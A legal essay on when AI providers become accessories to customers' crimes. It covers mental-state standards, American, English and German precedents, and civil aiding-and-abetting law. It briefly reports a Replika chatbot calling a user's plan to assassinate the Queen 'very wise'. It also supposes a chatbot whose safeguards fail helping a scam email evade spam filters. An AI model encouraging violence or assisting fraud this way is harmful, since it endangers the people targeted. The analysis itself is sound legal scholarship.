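# Knowledge and purpose as tests of AI providers' complicity in their customers' wrongdoing

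## What makes a supplier an accessory

Accessory liability, also called complicity or aiding and abetting, holds one person legally responsible for a wrong that someone else commits. Typical cases involve lookouts, getaway drivers and people who sell weapons. Companies that supply AI models now face, on a far larger scale, the question of whether they are accessories too. Suppose a customer uses a company's model to run a fraud or plan an attack, and it later emerges that an employee or monitoring software had detected something suspicious. Whether the company shares responsibility depends largely on its state of mind. It may have wanted the wrong to succeed, known about it without caring, suspected it, or missed what any competent company would have spotted.

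Courts already have similar cases before them. In February 2026, a mass shooting took place at a secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. In September, teachers, students and a principal who had been there sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in a federal court in California. They allege that the company knew the chief suspect was planning the attack and made a "conscious decision" not to warn the authorities, according to *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (The Straits Times, 2026). *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that the suits also allege that OpenAI's global affairs team overruled recommendations to alert the police, which OpenAI denies. The province then also sued OpenAI over the failure to notify anyone, according to *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting* (Moon,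 2026).

Those complaints are largely about silence. Accessory liability is about help, and the two come apart more often than one might expect.

### Principal and accessory

The principal is the person who commits the wrong. An accessory assists or encourages the principal, and in criminal law is guilty of the same offence. Someone who provides the gun for a bank robbery is guilty of robbery, even if he wasn't there. *R v Jogee* (Hughes and Toulson, 2016), in which the UK Supreme Court restated the English rules, divides accessory liability into a conduct element (the accessory helped or encouraged the principal) and a mental element (the accessory intended to help or encourage, and knew the facts that made the principal's act a crime). American federal law has the same two parts. The US Supreme Court's opinion in *Rosemond v. United States* (Kagan, 2014) describes them as an affirmative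 act that furthers the offence and an intent to facilitate it.

The conduct element is easy to satisfy. Help can take almost any form, and English prosecutors do not have to prove that it made any difference to the outcome. Help does not count if it is so remote in time or circumstances that nobody could realistically connect it with the crime, but a model that wrote the emails for a fraud is nowhere near that remote. So in criminal law, a supplier's guilt depends mostly on the mental element. Many civil tests are stricter about conduct and require substantial assistance.

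AI complicates this because the software that gives the help has no mind that the law recognises. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, discusses Jaswant Singh Chail, who in 2021 told a companion chatbot on the app Replika that his purpose was to assassinate the Queen. The chatbot replied, "That's very wise." Krook thinks a human who had written such replies would probably have been guilty as an accessory. A chatbot cannot be guilty, so any guilty mind has to belong to a person or a company, and quite possibly nobody at the company saw the exchange.

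Hughes and Toulson discuss two older cases that show how much detail an accessory must know. In one, a member of a Northern Irish terrorist group guided a car to a country inn, knowing that the men in it planned a violent attack but not whether they would shoot or bomb. That was enough to convict him. In the other, an appeal court quashed the convictions of solicitors who had handled the sale of a house, because they did not know that the builder had already taken an illegal extra £250 from the buyer, which made the sale a crime. On the reasoning in these cases, a provider that knew a customer was running some sort of fraud could not escape liability because it had guessed the wrong sort.

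### The ladder of mental states

The standard American definitions come from the *Model Penal Code*, a template that the American Law Institute drafted for legislatures. It defines four mental states, which H2O's casebook note *MPC culpability definitions* ranks from most to least culpable: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. For suppliers, it helps to add wilful blindness just below knowledge, and constructive knowledge at the bottom, where it plays much the same role as negligence.

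Suppose a hardware dealer sells bolt cutters to a man who uses them that night to break into a warehouse.

| Mental state | What it means | The dealer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose | He acts in order that the wrong should happen or become easier | He is getting a share of the haul, and picks out the pair that will cut the warehouse's lock |
| Knowledge | He is practically certain that his help will serve the wrong, whether or not he wants that | The customer tells him the plan. He doesn't care, and charges the usual price |
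| Wilful blindness | He believes the fact is highly probable and deliberately avoids confirming it | The customer starts to explain what tonight's job is. The dealer, who has a very good idea, tells him to stop talking |
| Recklessness | He consciously disregards a substantial and unjustified risk | The customer asks odd questions about alarms. The dealer thinks he could be a burglar and sells anyway |
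| Constructive knowledge | A reasonable dealer would have known, and this one did not | The police sent every shop in town a description of the man. The dealer never opened the letter |

Proof of a more culpable mental state satisfies a rule that requires only a less culpable one. A law that punishes recklessness therefore also covers a dealer who knew of the buyer's wrongdoing or intended to help with it.

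For businesses, the distinction between purpose and knowledge matters most, because a seller who knows about a customer's crime usually wants only the money. In a footnote to *Rosemond* (FindLaw's text), the Supreme Court described a gun shop owner who sells to a criminal "knowing but not caring how the gun will be used", but expressed no view on whether such a seller could be an accessory. Courts have not all agreed on whether to require purpose or knowledge.

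Wilful blindness has two competing definitions. Under the *Model Penal Code*, awareness of a high probability that a fact exists counts as knowledge unless the person actually believes the fact is untrue. The person need not have avoided finding out. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011, text on FindLaw), the Supreme Court held that a wilfully blind person must both believe that a fact is highly probable and take deliberate actions to avoid learning it. The defendant, a Hong Kong company called Pentalpha, had copied a French rival's deep fryer from a unit it bought in Hong Kong, which had no US patent markings because it was made for sale outside the United States. Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him that the design was a copy. The Court concluded that Pentalpha met both requirements. It rejected the lower court's looser test, deliberate indifference to a known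 risk, because that test would have covered people who were merely reckless.

So a dealer who is fairly sure but never asks might count as knowing under the *Model Penal Code* and as at most reckless under *Global-Tech*. A company that collects warnings about its customers but doesn't read them is in a similar position.

Below knowledge, recklessness differs from negligence in that the reckless dealer saw the risk and went ahead. The dealer with the unopened letter didn't see the risk, but is faulted because he should have. Even for negligence, the *Model Penal Code* requires a gross deviation from reasonable care, so an ordinary slip is not enough.

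The ladder measures how sure the dealer is, but not what he is sure of. A chain that sells a hundred thousand bolt cutters a year can be practically certain that some of them go to burglars without knowing which customers are the burglars. If only certainty counted, the chain would be on the second rung from the top. But it has only general knowledge that some customers do wrong, not specific knowledge of which customer is doing which wrong. Any AI provider with millions of users has this general knowledge more or less automatically.

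### Guilt, damages, breach and blame

"Responsible" can mean several things here, and a company can be responsible in one sense and clear in another.

To convict an accessory of the principal's offence, a prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. In a civil case, a victim sues, usually for money, and has to prove less. Civil and criminal law borrow from each other. In *Global-Tech*, a civil patent suit, the Court took the idea of wilful blindness from criminal law. Civil and criminal proceedings can also run side by side. *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing* (Rohrer, 2026) reported that Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, filed a civil case against OpenAI on June 1, 2026, after starting an investigation that later widened to possible criminal charges.

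Breaching a regulation often requires no guilty mind. The *Model Penal Code* drops its mental requirements for minor violations, and for offences where the legislature plainly meant liability to be absolute. A town could require the hardware dealer to record the name of everyone who buys bolt cutters, and fine him for failing to do so even if nobody ever broke into anything.

Under the *Model Penal Code*, a failure to act is not a crime unless the law imposes a duty to act. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) notes one such duty: American law requires model providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material. Where no duty exists, a provider does not become an accessory just by keeping quiet about a dangerous customer. Continuing to serve that customer is an act, so this rule does not cover it.

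A company can also commit an offence of its own, without assisting anyone else's. *Artificial Guilt?*, Just Security's guide to criminal liability for AI for practising lawyers, cites Indiana's prosecution of Ford for reckless homicide after a fire in the fuel tank of a Pinto killed three people. The jury acquitted Ford. The charge concerned Ford's own conduct in building the car. Arguments about AI companies easily shift between this kind of claim and complicity, but the mental state that suffices for one may not suffice for the other.

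Moral blame doesn't depend on the law. The dealer who heard the plan and didn't care behaved badly even if no law applies to him, while the dealer who left a page of his register blank may only have forgotten to fill it in. The ladder is itself a moral ranking, which is why people also use it outside the law. But a conviction has more serious consequences than a bad reputation, and showing that a company behaved disgracefully does not settle whether it is an accomplice.

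### What different providers can see and stop

In *Rosemond*, Kagan held that an accomplice must learn of the crime while he can still act on that knowledge, most obviously by walking away. The hardware dealer's part ends when the customer leaves the shop, so a dealer who reads about the burglary in the next morning's paper learned too late. A company that runs a model on its own servers can still act on what it learns while the account stays open, because every answer is a new piece of help. What it learns about a customer therefore bears on any answer it supplies afterwards.

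How much a provider learns about its customers' use of a model depends on how it supplies the model. Just Security uses "operator" for a company that makes a model and also runs the interface people use, as with a commercial chatbot. Operators can learn the most and have the most control, because they can monitor conversations, change what the model refuses to do, and close accounts.

In the same guide, an "integrator" builds someone else's model into its own service, as a bank does when it offers a customer service chatbot. The bank can monitor its own users, while the model's maker sees requests arriving from the bank. OpenAI's developer documentation describes abuse monitoring logs that may contain prompts, responses and the outputs of automated classifiers, which the company keeps by default for up to 30 days. The maker can therefore review the bank's requests, but it may not know which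 customer wrote a given prompt, and closing the bank's account would cut off all of the bank's customers.

Negotiated contracts can further limit what a provider sees of its customers' activity. OpenAI lets approved customers keep their content out of its monitoring logs, and those customers then become responsible for their own users' compliance. In August 2026 the company previewed a system in which automated checks look for patterns of misuse across a customer's interactions and report only the type of activity and its severity. OpenAI's staff cannot read the content, even when the system flags it. There are decent reasons for this, since some customers handle health records and other people's finances. But OpenAI reserves the right in its documentation to withdraw these terms from a particular customer, on written notice, where that is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe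 risks. Its staff may then review flagged content.

A custom contract can also increase a provider's knowledge, because engineers who spend months adapting a model to a client's work will learn a great deal about what the client does, whatever the logs contain. They are also giving tailored assistance, which looks quite different from a neutral service that anyone can buy on the same terms.

Finally, a company can publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, for anyone to download. The company is then in the hardware dealer's position again, because the model runs on other people's machines. It can't read logs or close accounts, and it learns of misuse only from others. Any help it gives happens at release, though later updates or support for a particular user would count as new help. The closest official American statement in Just Security is an August 2025 speech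 by Matthew Galeotti, then acting head of the Justice Department's criminal division. He said that a developer who merely contributes code to an open-source project, without specific intent to assist a crime, is not criminally liable. He was speaking about digital assets, and a speech about charging policy doesn't bind courts.

### Five test cases

The rival standards are easiest to compare when the facts are fixed. In each of these cases, the customer goes on to commit the wrong with the model's help, so only the provider's state of mind is in dispute. Cases A to C involve an ordinary service and differ in what the provider has found out. In D and E, the provider has done more than run an ordinary service.

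- Case A: The provider knows from aggregate figures that some of its customers commit fraud. It cannot tell which ones, and it continues to serve everybody.
- Case B: An automated system has flagged an account for possible fraud. No employee has looked at the flag, and service continues.
- Case C: One of the provider's investigators has confirmed that an account is running a fraud. Service continues.
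- Case D: The provider adapts a model for a state security agency that has a documented record of torture.
- Case E: The provider advertises to criminals that its model has no safeguards.

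## Purpose and knowledge in domestic criminal law

In Case C, an investigator has confirmed that an account is running a fraud, and the company keeps serving it. If an accessory must act with purpose, the company is probably not an accomplice, since it wants only the subscription fee, but if knowledge is enough, it is. American federal judges took both positions within eighteen months, and the Supreme Court has never quite chosen between them.

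### Hand and Parker

The classic statement of the purpose test comes from *United States v. Peoni* (1938), decided by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York. Joseph Peoni sold counterfeit bills in the Bronx to a man called Regno, who resold them to a man called Dorsey. Police caught Dorsey trying to pass them in Brooklyn. All three men knew the bills were fake. Prosecutors argued that Peoni was an accessory to Dorsey's possession because resale was a natural consequence of putting the bills into circulation.

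Judge Learned Hand replied that this would be enough in a civil suit. To find the criminal rule, he went through English statutes and treatises from the fourteenth century onwards, which listed people who "procure", "counsel", "command" or "abet". He concluded that these words all implied a purpose and had nothing to do with how probable the crime was. An accessory must take part in the venture "as in something that he wishes to bring about". Peoni had no interest in what became of the bills once Regno had paid him, so the court reversed his conviction. The Supreme Court adopted Hand's wording in 1949.

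Judge John Parker gave the opposing view in the Fourth Circuit's *Backun v. United States* (1940). Backun kept stolen silverware in New York, where there was no second-hand market for it. He sold it cheaply, and partly on credit, to Zucker, who toured the pawnshops of the South. The crime was transporting stolen goods across state lines, which Zucker did and Backun did not. Parker upheld Backun's conviction as an accessory and went on to discuss sellers in general. He argued that someone who sells a gun to a man he knows is buying it to commit a murder could hardly escape conviction by showing that he had charged the full price. The seller would certainly be guilty if he had given the gun away, and Parker could not see why taking money for it should make him innocent. In Parker's view, the seller could have refused, and by going ahead he assents to the crime. Parker limited this argument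 to felonies, which he thought every citizen had a moral duty to prevent.

Neither judge needed so broad a rule to decide his case. Peoni knew only that Regno would probably resell the bills to somebody, so he might also have been acquitted under a strict knowledge test. Backun, as Parker pointed out, not only knew Zucker's plans but wanted to sell to him because he would take the silver south, so he might well have been convicted under a purpose test. The two best-known American statements on the question therefore come from cases that could have gone the same way under either test.

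### Sugar, morphine and telephone messages

Parker was partly answering another opinion by Hand, about people who had supplied bootleggers. Many lawyers must have hoped for a ruling on suppliers when the U.S. Supreme Court heard that case as *United States v. Falcone* (1940). Prosecutors had indicted 68 people over 22 illegal stills around Utica, New York. Five of those convicted dealt in sugar, yeast or cans. The evidence that they knew where their goods were going was thin in places, and included visits to a restaurant that some of the distillers used, one visit being to collect money for the Red Cross. The evidence was stronger against a grocer called Alberico, who had refused a distiller credit because "your business is too risky".

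Hand's court had assumed that all five knew, and reversed their convictions anyway. The Supreme Court agreed with the result for a much narrower reason. Conspiracy is an agreement, and the prosecution had not shown that the sellers knew the distillers were conspiring with one another. Nobody had charged the sellers with aiding the distilling itself. *Falcone* therefore protects suppliers less than its reputation suggests, because the Court did not decide whether the sellers could have been convicted of aiding.

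Three years later, in *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a mail-order drug wholesaler in Buffalo. One of its customers was John Tate, a doctor in a South Carolina town of about 2,000 people. An average doctor needed no more than 400 quarter-grain morphine tablets a year. By the second half of 1939, Tate was receiving 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month, at least 300 times as much morphine. He sold it to addicts and dealers.

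In 1936 the Bureau of Narcotics warned the company that convicted doctors were using it as a source of supply. About 27% of the 204 doctors convicted were its customers, although more than 1,350 wholesalers were in the business. The company stopped listing morphine in lots of 5,000 tablets but kept offering lots of 500 and 1,000 at attractive discounts. When Tate once ordered 1,100 tablets on a single form, the company sent him 1,000, told him to reorder the rest separately, and attached a red sticker suggesting that he stock up while the discounts lasted.

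Justice Wiley Rutledge's opinion rests on the difference between morphine and sugar. Morphine is dangerous and its sale is legally restricted, so a seller can infer far more about a buyer from a huge order of morphine than from a huge order of sugar. Discounts and advertising attract new lawful customers for sugar but mostly create addicts when used to sell morphine. Someone who pushes sales of such a drug to a buyer like Tate goes beyond knowledge and indifference to "informed and interested cooperation". In a footnote, however, Rutledge left open the possibility that a seller could keep supplying a buyer, knowing of the buyer's wrongful use, without being guilty, provided that the seller did nothing to stimulate the purchases.

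That footnote would help the provider in Case C, at least against a conspiracy charge. A general-purpose chatbot is more like sugar than morphine, and merely leaving an account open doesn't stimulate anything. That would change if a salesperson saw the account's heavy usage, knew the reason for it, and offered a volume discount. A model built to write malware is harder to class as sugar. But Rutledge relied on legal restrictions as well as danger, so the comparison to morphine is weaker where no law restricts the model's sale.

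*People v. Lauria*, a 1967 decision of the California Court of Appeal, is the fullest attempt to turn these cases into a rule. Louis Lauria ran a telephone answering service in Los Angeles. An undercover policewoman signed up, hinting broadly that she was a prostitute, and the office manager assured her that the service was discreet. After his arrest, Lauria said that he served only nine or ten prostitutes, while a competitor served 60 or 70, and that "as long as they pay their bills we tolerate them." He admitted knowing that one of them, Terry, was a prostitute, having been her customer himself.

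So there was no doubt about knowledge, and it was specific knowledge of at least one customer. But the charge was conspiracy to commit prostitution, and Justice Macklin Fleming held that a supplier must also intend to further the crime. Prosecutors can prove this directly, for example with evidence that the supplier advised customers on how to use the service illegally. Otherwise a court may infer intent from knowledge combined with any of the following:

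- The supplier has a stake in the crime, as when he charges criminals an inflated price. Fleming's example was a man who let a prostitute use his room from 9 p.m. to 2 a.m. at a grossly excessive rent.
- The goods or services have no legitimate use. Marked cards sold to casinos are an example, and so is a directory made up almost entirely of prostitutes' advertisements.
- The buyer orders far more than any lawful business would need, or sales for illegal use make up a large share of the seller's trade.
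- The crime is serious.

None of these applied to Lauria. He charged the normal price for an ordinary service, prosecutors had not shown an unusual volume of business with prostitutes, and prostitution was a misdemeanour. Fleming worried that making suppliers act on what they knew about minor crimes would encourage "amateur law enforcement and private officiousness". The court upheld the dismissal of the charges.

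The last item on the list matters most for AI companies, because in it Fleming nearly concedes Parker's point. He thought an answering service might be guilty on knowledge alone if it knowingly continued to help customers extort ransom, distribute heroin or pass counterfeit money. He thought the same of someone who sells petrol knowing that the buyer will make firebombs with it. But he declined to extend this to every felony. A large fraud looks much more like counterfeiting than prostitution, so the provider in Case C could not rely on *Lauria* with much confidence. In Case A, the provider could point to its ordinary prices and its mostly lawful customers. In Case E, the advertisement would be direct evidence of intent.

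On the same day, the California Court of Appeal decided *People v. Roy*, about another answering service that the same policewoman had joined. Its operator, Theresa Roy, told the policewoman to check her customers' references and not to get greedy. Roy later put her in touch with a busier prostitute who could pass on customers. The court held that the advice alone would not have been enough but that the introduction was, and it restored the charges against Roy. It made no difference whether Roy earned anything extra. Arranging referrals had nothing to do with taking messages, and running a lawful business did not protect her when she also went into an unlawful one.

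Sheppard (2026), in *Who's guilty when AI helps kill?*, applies *Lauria* to a mass shooting at Florida State University. The gunman had asked ChatGPT about his gun and about when the student union was busiest. She argues that software has no desire for a crime to succeed, and that its developers would have a defence much like Lauria's if they had no stake in the crime. Her argument about software is convincing, but her argument about developers leaves out the passage in *Lauria* on serious crimes, which matters in a murder case. On the facts she describes, the better defence is that nobody at OpenAI is said to have known what the man was planning. If an employee had known and had let ChatGPT continue to help him, *Lauria* would be a risky case for the company to cite.

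### The rule that the American Law Institute rejected

The drafters of the *Model Penal Code* at first broadly sided with Parker. Their 1953 draft would have made someone an accomplice if he knew that another person was committing a crime or meant to commit one, and "knowingly, substantially facilitated" it. They included "substantially" to protect people whose help hardly mattered. The American Law Institute's members rejected the provision. Section 2.06 of the final 1962 code requires that an accomplice act "with the purpose of promoting or facilitating" the offence. It also covers someone who has a legal duty to prevent the offence and, with the same purpose, makes no proper effort to do so.

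The Institute's later commentary lists the difficult cases, including a landlord who knows that a tenant will open a brothel, a telephone company that knows a bookmaker is using its lines, and a farm boy who clears the ground for an illegal still. One rule had to cover them all, though some seem to deserve punishment and others don't. The penalty made the choice harder because, under the draft, the farm boy would have been convicted of illegal distilling, just like the distiller.

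The rejected draft would have made the provider in Case C liable as an accomplice, assuming that the model's help was substantial, but not the provider in Case A, which can't identify any person whose crime it is facilitating. Under the final text, neither would be liable unless a prosecutor could prove purpose from something more than continued service.

Federal law never adopted the code. The Supreme Court had a chance to settle the federal rule in *Rosemond v. United States*. Justus Rosemond took part in a marijuana deal in which the buyers ran off with the drugs and someone on the sellers' side fired at them. Prosecutors could not be sure that Rosemond was the shooter, so they argued that he had at least aided the use of a gun in a drug crime. Justice Kagan, writing for the Court, held that it was enough if he actively took part in the deal with advance knowledge that a confederate would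 carry a gun. He did not have to want the gun there. In a phrase that SCOTUSblog quotes, it does not matter whether such a person takes part "with a happy heart or a sense of foreboding".

Two footnotes make the Court's position unclear, though its reasoning seems to favor the knowledge test and SCOTUSblog thought the decision came close to settling the issue. One footnote leaves open the case of the gun shop owner who knows and doesn't care, and the other endorses Hand's 1938 formula. Justice Samuel Alito complained in a separate opinion that the majority used the two tests interchangeably and left the case law as conflicted as before.

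The two strands can be partly reconciled. Rosemond had joined the drug deal and wanted it to succeed. When he went ahead knowing about the gun, he chose an armed deal over no deal. A company with millions of customers hasn't joined any of their ventures in this way, and a report by one of its investigators doesn't make it a participant. So a prosecutor in Case C could quote *Rosemond* on knowledge, and the company could reply that the Court was talking about people already taking part in the crime.

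### Backpage and FedEx

Given these precedents, the evidence prosecutors can gather matters a great deal. Just Security compares two federal cases against companies known to have criminal customers.

Backpage was a classified advertising website that, according to the Justice Department, had become the internet's leading forum for prostitution. In 2018 the department seized it and indicted seven people who had created or run it. The main charge required proof of specific intent to promote or facilitate prostitution. Prosecutors alleged that staff removed explicit offers of sex for money from advertisements before publishing them, and told advertisers how to reword theirs to get past the site's own moderators. The company had also limited the number of reports it sent to the national centre for missing and exploited children, and had pursued the market that Craigslist left when it closed its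 adult section. The chief executive and the sales director pleaded guilty and testified against the others. In 2023 a jury convicted three more executives, but one of them, the co-founder Michael Lacey, only of a money-laundering offence.

FedEx was indicted in 2014 for shipping drugs for online pharmacies that sold them without valid prescriptions. The indictment alleged that the Drug Enforcement Administration, the Food and Drug Administration and members of Congress had warned the company, and that it kept shipping for some pharmacies after learning that their owners had been arrested or convicted. Its competitor UPS settled similar allegations for $40 million. FedEx went to trial, and the government dropped the case four days in without explanation. The judge had just asked to hear from two drug enforcement agents who dealt with FedEx regularly and had never told it to stop.

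Just Security derives three factors from the contrast between Backpage and FedEx. The first is how specific the help is. Backpage's staff worked on individual advertisements, while FedEx moved parcels. The second is whether the help mainly benefits criminals, as advice on disguising prostitution advertisements does, or is the same service everybody gets. The third is how far the company shaped its business around the crime. Under these factors, a generative AI company would be at risk if it made prohibited content easier to generate, taught users to get around safeguards, or cultivated criminal customers. A company that runs a general-purpose system used mostly for lawful ends would be hard to convict, even if it had been warned about misuse.

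The factors are sensible, but the FedEx half of the comparison is weak evidence because no court ruled that the company's alleged conduct was lawful. The government dropped the case, and the agents' silence may have damaged it more than any legal principle about parcels did. A company that had received a clear written instruction to stop serving a named customer would be in a worse position than FedEx was.

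Granularity also works differently for AI. If a user asks a chatbot to make a scam email less likely to trip a spam filter and its safeguards fail, the chatbot will do for that email roughly what Backpage's staff did for advertisements. The help is detailed and made to order, but no employee chose to give it. If granularity matters because it shows what the staff intended, the chatbot's output is very weak evidence. It is stronger evidence if employees had read earlier emails of the same kind and left the model unchanged. Case D is closer to Backpage because the provider's own engineers adapt the model. A prosecutor would still need evidence that the engineers meant to assist torture, or at least knew that the system would be used for it. An agency's documented record of torture is a warning, but the agency might use the model for other work, such as processing visa applications.

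The guide supports its reading with *Twitter v. Taamneh*, a civil case about terrorists' use of social media, and Galeotti's August 2025 speech for the Justice Department, which went beyond open-source code. He said that, in general, "developers of neutral tools, with no criminal intent" should not be held responsible for other people's misuse of them. He described the law as technology neutral, so it is reasonable to expect federal prosecutors to take a similar line on AI. But his assurance covers only developers without criminal intent, who have committed no crime under a purpose test anyway. The speech doesn't resolve whether a developer who knows about a particular crime and keeps helping has that intent. It also doesn't bind state prosecutors, such as those investigating OpenAI in Florida.

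### Where knowledge is enough

The guide concludes that knowledge alone, even combined with indifference or assistance, is "generally insufficient" for secondary criminal liability. This is a fair summary of how federal prosecutors approach aiding and abetting, but a much less reliable one of American criminal law as a whole.

In Washington state, a person who aids a crime "with knowledge that it will promote or facilitate" it is an accomplice, even if that was not their purpose. Microsoft and Amazon, which both sell access to AI models, are based there. The state's supreme court held in 2000 that the accomplice must know of the crime charged, not just that some crime was planned. Case C would meet that test, but Case A would not.

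Other states have created a separate, lesser offence for people who help without sharing the criminal's purpose, so the farm boy would receive a smaller punishment. Tennessee's version closely resembles the draft that the American Law Institute rejected. It covers someone who knows that another person intends a specific felony and knowingly gives substantial assistance, and it ranks one class below the felony itself. New York's offence of criminal facilitation requires less than knowledge. It applies to anyone who believes it probable that he is aiding a person who intends to commit a crime, provides that person with the means or opportunity, and in fact aids a felony. For most felonies this is a misdemeanour with a maximum of 364 days in jail, but facilitating a murder is itself a serious felony.

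New York's statute could apply to the provider in Case C even if its investigator had concluded only that the account was probably fraudulent. It might also apply in Case B if somebody had read the flag and believed it. So a company that has concluded it lacks both purpose and certainty may still have committed an offence in New York.

Congress has made it a crime to knowingly provide "material support or resources" to a designated foreign terrorist organisation, even if the support is not linked to any particular attack. The offence carries up to 20 years in prison, and support includes services, training and expert advice. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the plaintiffs wanted to teach members of the Kurdistan Workers' Party to use international law to resolve disputes peacefully, and to help the Tamil Tigers with lawful activities. They argued that the law should apply only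 to people who intended to further a group's terrorism. The Supreme Court rejected this argument by six votes to three, holding that it is enough to know that the group is designated or engages in terrorism. It reasoned that even peaceful help can free up a group's resources for violence and lend it legitimacy. Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, would have required more than this knowledge to punish teaching and advocacy.

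A provider that knows an account belongs to such a group therefore takes a grave risk by serving it, even if the group uses the model only to translate press releases. That risk doesn't depend on the provider's purpose or on the guide's three factors.

Accepting fees can also create liability. Under federal money-laundering law, it is an offence to knowingly make a bank transaction of more than $10,000 in the proceeds of certain crimes, including wire fraud. The defendant need not have wanted to hide the money or help the fraud. If the account in Case C belongs to a large operation that pays its bills with money it has stolen, and the company knows this, accepting a payment of more than $10,000 could itself be a crime.

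### English and German law

English law does not generally require an accessory to want the crime to happen. In *National Coal Board v Gamble* (1959), a lorry driver loaded up with coal at a colliery, and the Board's weighbridge operator told him that his lorry was over the legal weight. The driver said he would risk it, and the operator gave him the ticket he needed to leave. The court convicted the Board of aiding the driver's offence, by two judges to one. Mr Justice Devlin used Parker's example of the gun seller to reason that someone interested only in the profit can still be an aider and abettor.

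Devlin thought it mattered that the weighbridge operator could have refused, because the coal did not belong to the buyer until the ticket was issued. If it had, the operator would merely have been handing over the buyer's own property. An AI company that can suspend an account under its own terms is in the same position as the operator.

The UK Supreme Court's decision in *Jogee* moved the language of English law towards intention. For the previous three decades, people who set out together to commit one crime could be convicted of another if they had merely foreseen that one of the group might commit it. Lord Hughes and Lord Toulson held that foresight is evidence of intention and no longer a substitute for it. But they did not require the accessory to desire the principal's crime, and gave an arms supplier as an example of someone who might intend to assist without any positive wish that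 a particular offence should take place. English courts also allow juries to find that a person intended a result which he knew was virtually certain. The arms supplier example suggests that *Jogee* changed little for indifferent suppliers, although some lawyers read the decision as making them harder to convict. A provider in Case C would still be at risk of liability in England.

Parliament went further in section 45 of the Serious Crime Act 2007, which makes it an offence to do something capable of encouraging or assisting a crime, believing that the crime will be committed and that the act will encourage or assist it. The crime need not happen. Read literally, section 45 might even cover the provider in Case A, which believes that some frauds will take place with its help. The Act provides a defence for people who acted reasonably in the circumstances they knew of, and a court must consider,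 among other things, how serious the expected crime was. Running a useful public service with a fraud team would presumably count as reasonable, but continuing to serve a confirmed fraudster would be much harder to defend.

German law ordinarily requires a lower mental state, somewhere near recklessness. A helper need only recognise that he may be assisting a crime and accept that possibility. This test would be far too broad for shops and banks, so the Federal Court of Justice has a special rule for everyday professional acts, which it applied in 2000 to bank staff who had helped customers move money abroad anonymously to evade tax. If the customer's activity is aimed exclusively at a crime and the helper knows it, the help loses its everyday character and is punishable. If the helper merely thinks that a crime is possible, he is normally not liable, unless the risk he recognised was so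 high that he had in effect made it his business to support someone plainly inclined to crime.

Of all these rules, the German one was designed most directly for neutral services, and it sorts the test cases fairly well. The provider in Case A is not liable because it knows only that some customers commit fraud. In Case C, if the account exists only for fraud, the provider's indifference is no defence. A provider that tries to attract criminals, as in Case E, falls within the exception even if it never learns what any one of them is planning. The rule is less clear about a customer who runs a real business and a fraud from the same account, since a court would have to decide which activity each piece of help served. Germany also punishes helpers less severely than principals, which makes a knowledge test easier to accept there than in a system that would convict both of the same offence.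 It can fine companies but convicts only human beings of crimes, so a prosecutor in Case C would have to start with the investigator, or with whichever manager read the report and left the account open.

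## Civil liability of service providers in the United States

Learned Hand thought Joseph Peoni, whose conviction he reversed in 1938, could have lost a civil suit on the same facts. In American law, civil liability still looks easier to establish than criminal liability, because the usual civil test requires only that an accessory know about the wrong and give substantial help, whether or not he wanted the wrong to succeed. The provider in Case C, which keeps serving a confirmed fraudster, seems to meet that test. But in three decisions since 2023 the Supreme Court has made such claims much harder to win against companies that serve the general public, partly by using Hand's criminal formula in civil cases.

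### Knowledge plus substantial assistance

The common-law test comes from section 876(b) of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of American case law by the American Law Institute. The Restatement is not binding, but many state courts follow it. Under the test, a person is liable for someone else's wrong if he knows that the conduct is a breach of duty and gives the wrongdoer "substantial assistance or encouragement".

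Section 8A of the same work defines intent to include both the results a person wants and the results he believes are substantially certain to follow from what he does. The latter would count as knowledge under the *Model Penal Code*. In tort law, then, a court can find that a supplier who only wanted his fee intended to help a fraud, if he believed that his service was substantially certain to help it.

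The best-known application is *Halberstam v. Welch*, which the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. decided in 1983. Bernard Welch, a burglar, killed Michael Halberstam, a doctor who had come home and surprised him. Welch lived with Linda Hamilton, who handled the records and paperwork for his sales of stolen antiques, gold and silver. She said she had known nothing about the burglaries. The courts did not believe her and held her liable for the killing, although nobody suggested that she had planned or expected it.

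The appeals court required that Welch's wrong had caused the injury, that Hamilton was generally aware of playing a part in something illegal, and that she knowingly gave substantial help. It used six factors to decide whether the help was substantial:

- **The nature of the wrong:** Welch's business depended on turning stolen goods into respectable money, which was the part Hamilton helped with.
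- **The amount and kind of help:** Her work was modest on any given day but important over time.
- **Presence:** She was not at the scene.
- **Relationship to the wrongdoer:** She was his companion and, in effect, his office staff.
- **State of mind:** She knew the enterprise was illegal and, the court inferred, wanted it to succeed.
- **Duration:** She helped for about five years.

State of mind appears twice in this scheme, as a separate requirement and as a factor in whether the help was substantial. That overlap later let the Supreme Court treat a stronger showing of either state of mind or substantial help as making up for a weaker showing of the other. Since Hamilton apparently wanted the business to prosper, *Halberstam* is an imperfect precedent for holding an indifferent supplier liable.

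### What the platforms knew about ISIS

In 2016 Congress allowed victims of terrorism to sue anyone who "aids and abets, by knowingly providing substantial assistance" to certain terrorist acts, and endorsed *Halberstam* as the framework for such claims. The Supreme Court interpreted this law in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). A gunman had killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub on behalf of ISIS, and relatives of one victim sued Twitter, Facebook and Google.

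The plaintiffs alleged that ISIS supporters had used the platforms for years to recruit and raise money, and that the companies knew this and removed too little ISIS material. They also alleged that recommendation algorithms had shown ISIS content to likely sympathisers, and that Google had shared advertising revenue with ISIS. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for a unanimous Court, accepted that these allegations, if true, satisfied the first two parts of the *Halberstam* test and showed that the companies knew they were playing some sort of role in ISIS's activities. The claim failed because the companies had not knowingly given substantial help to the attack.

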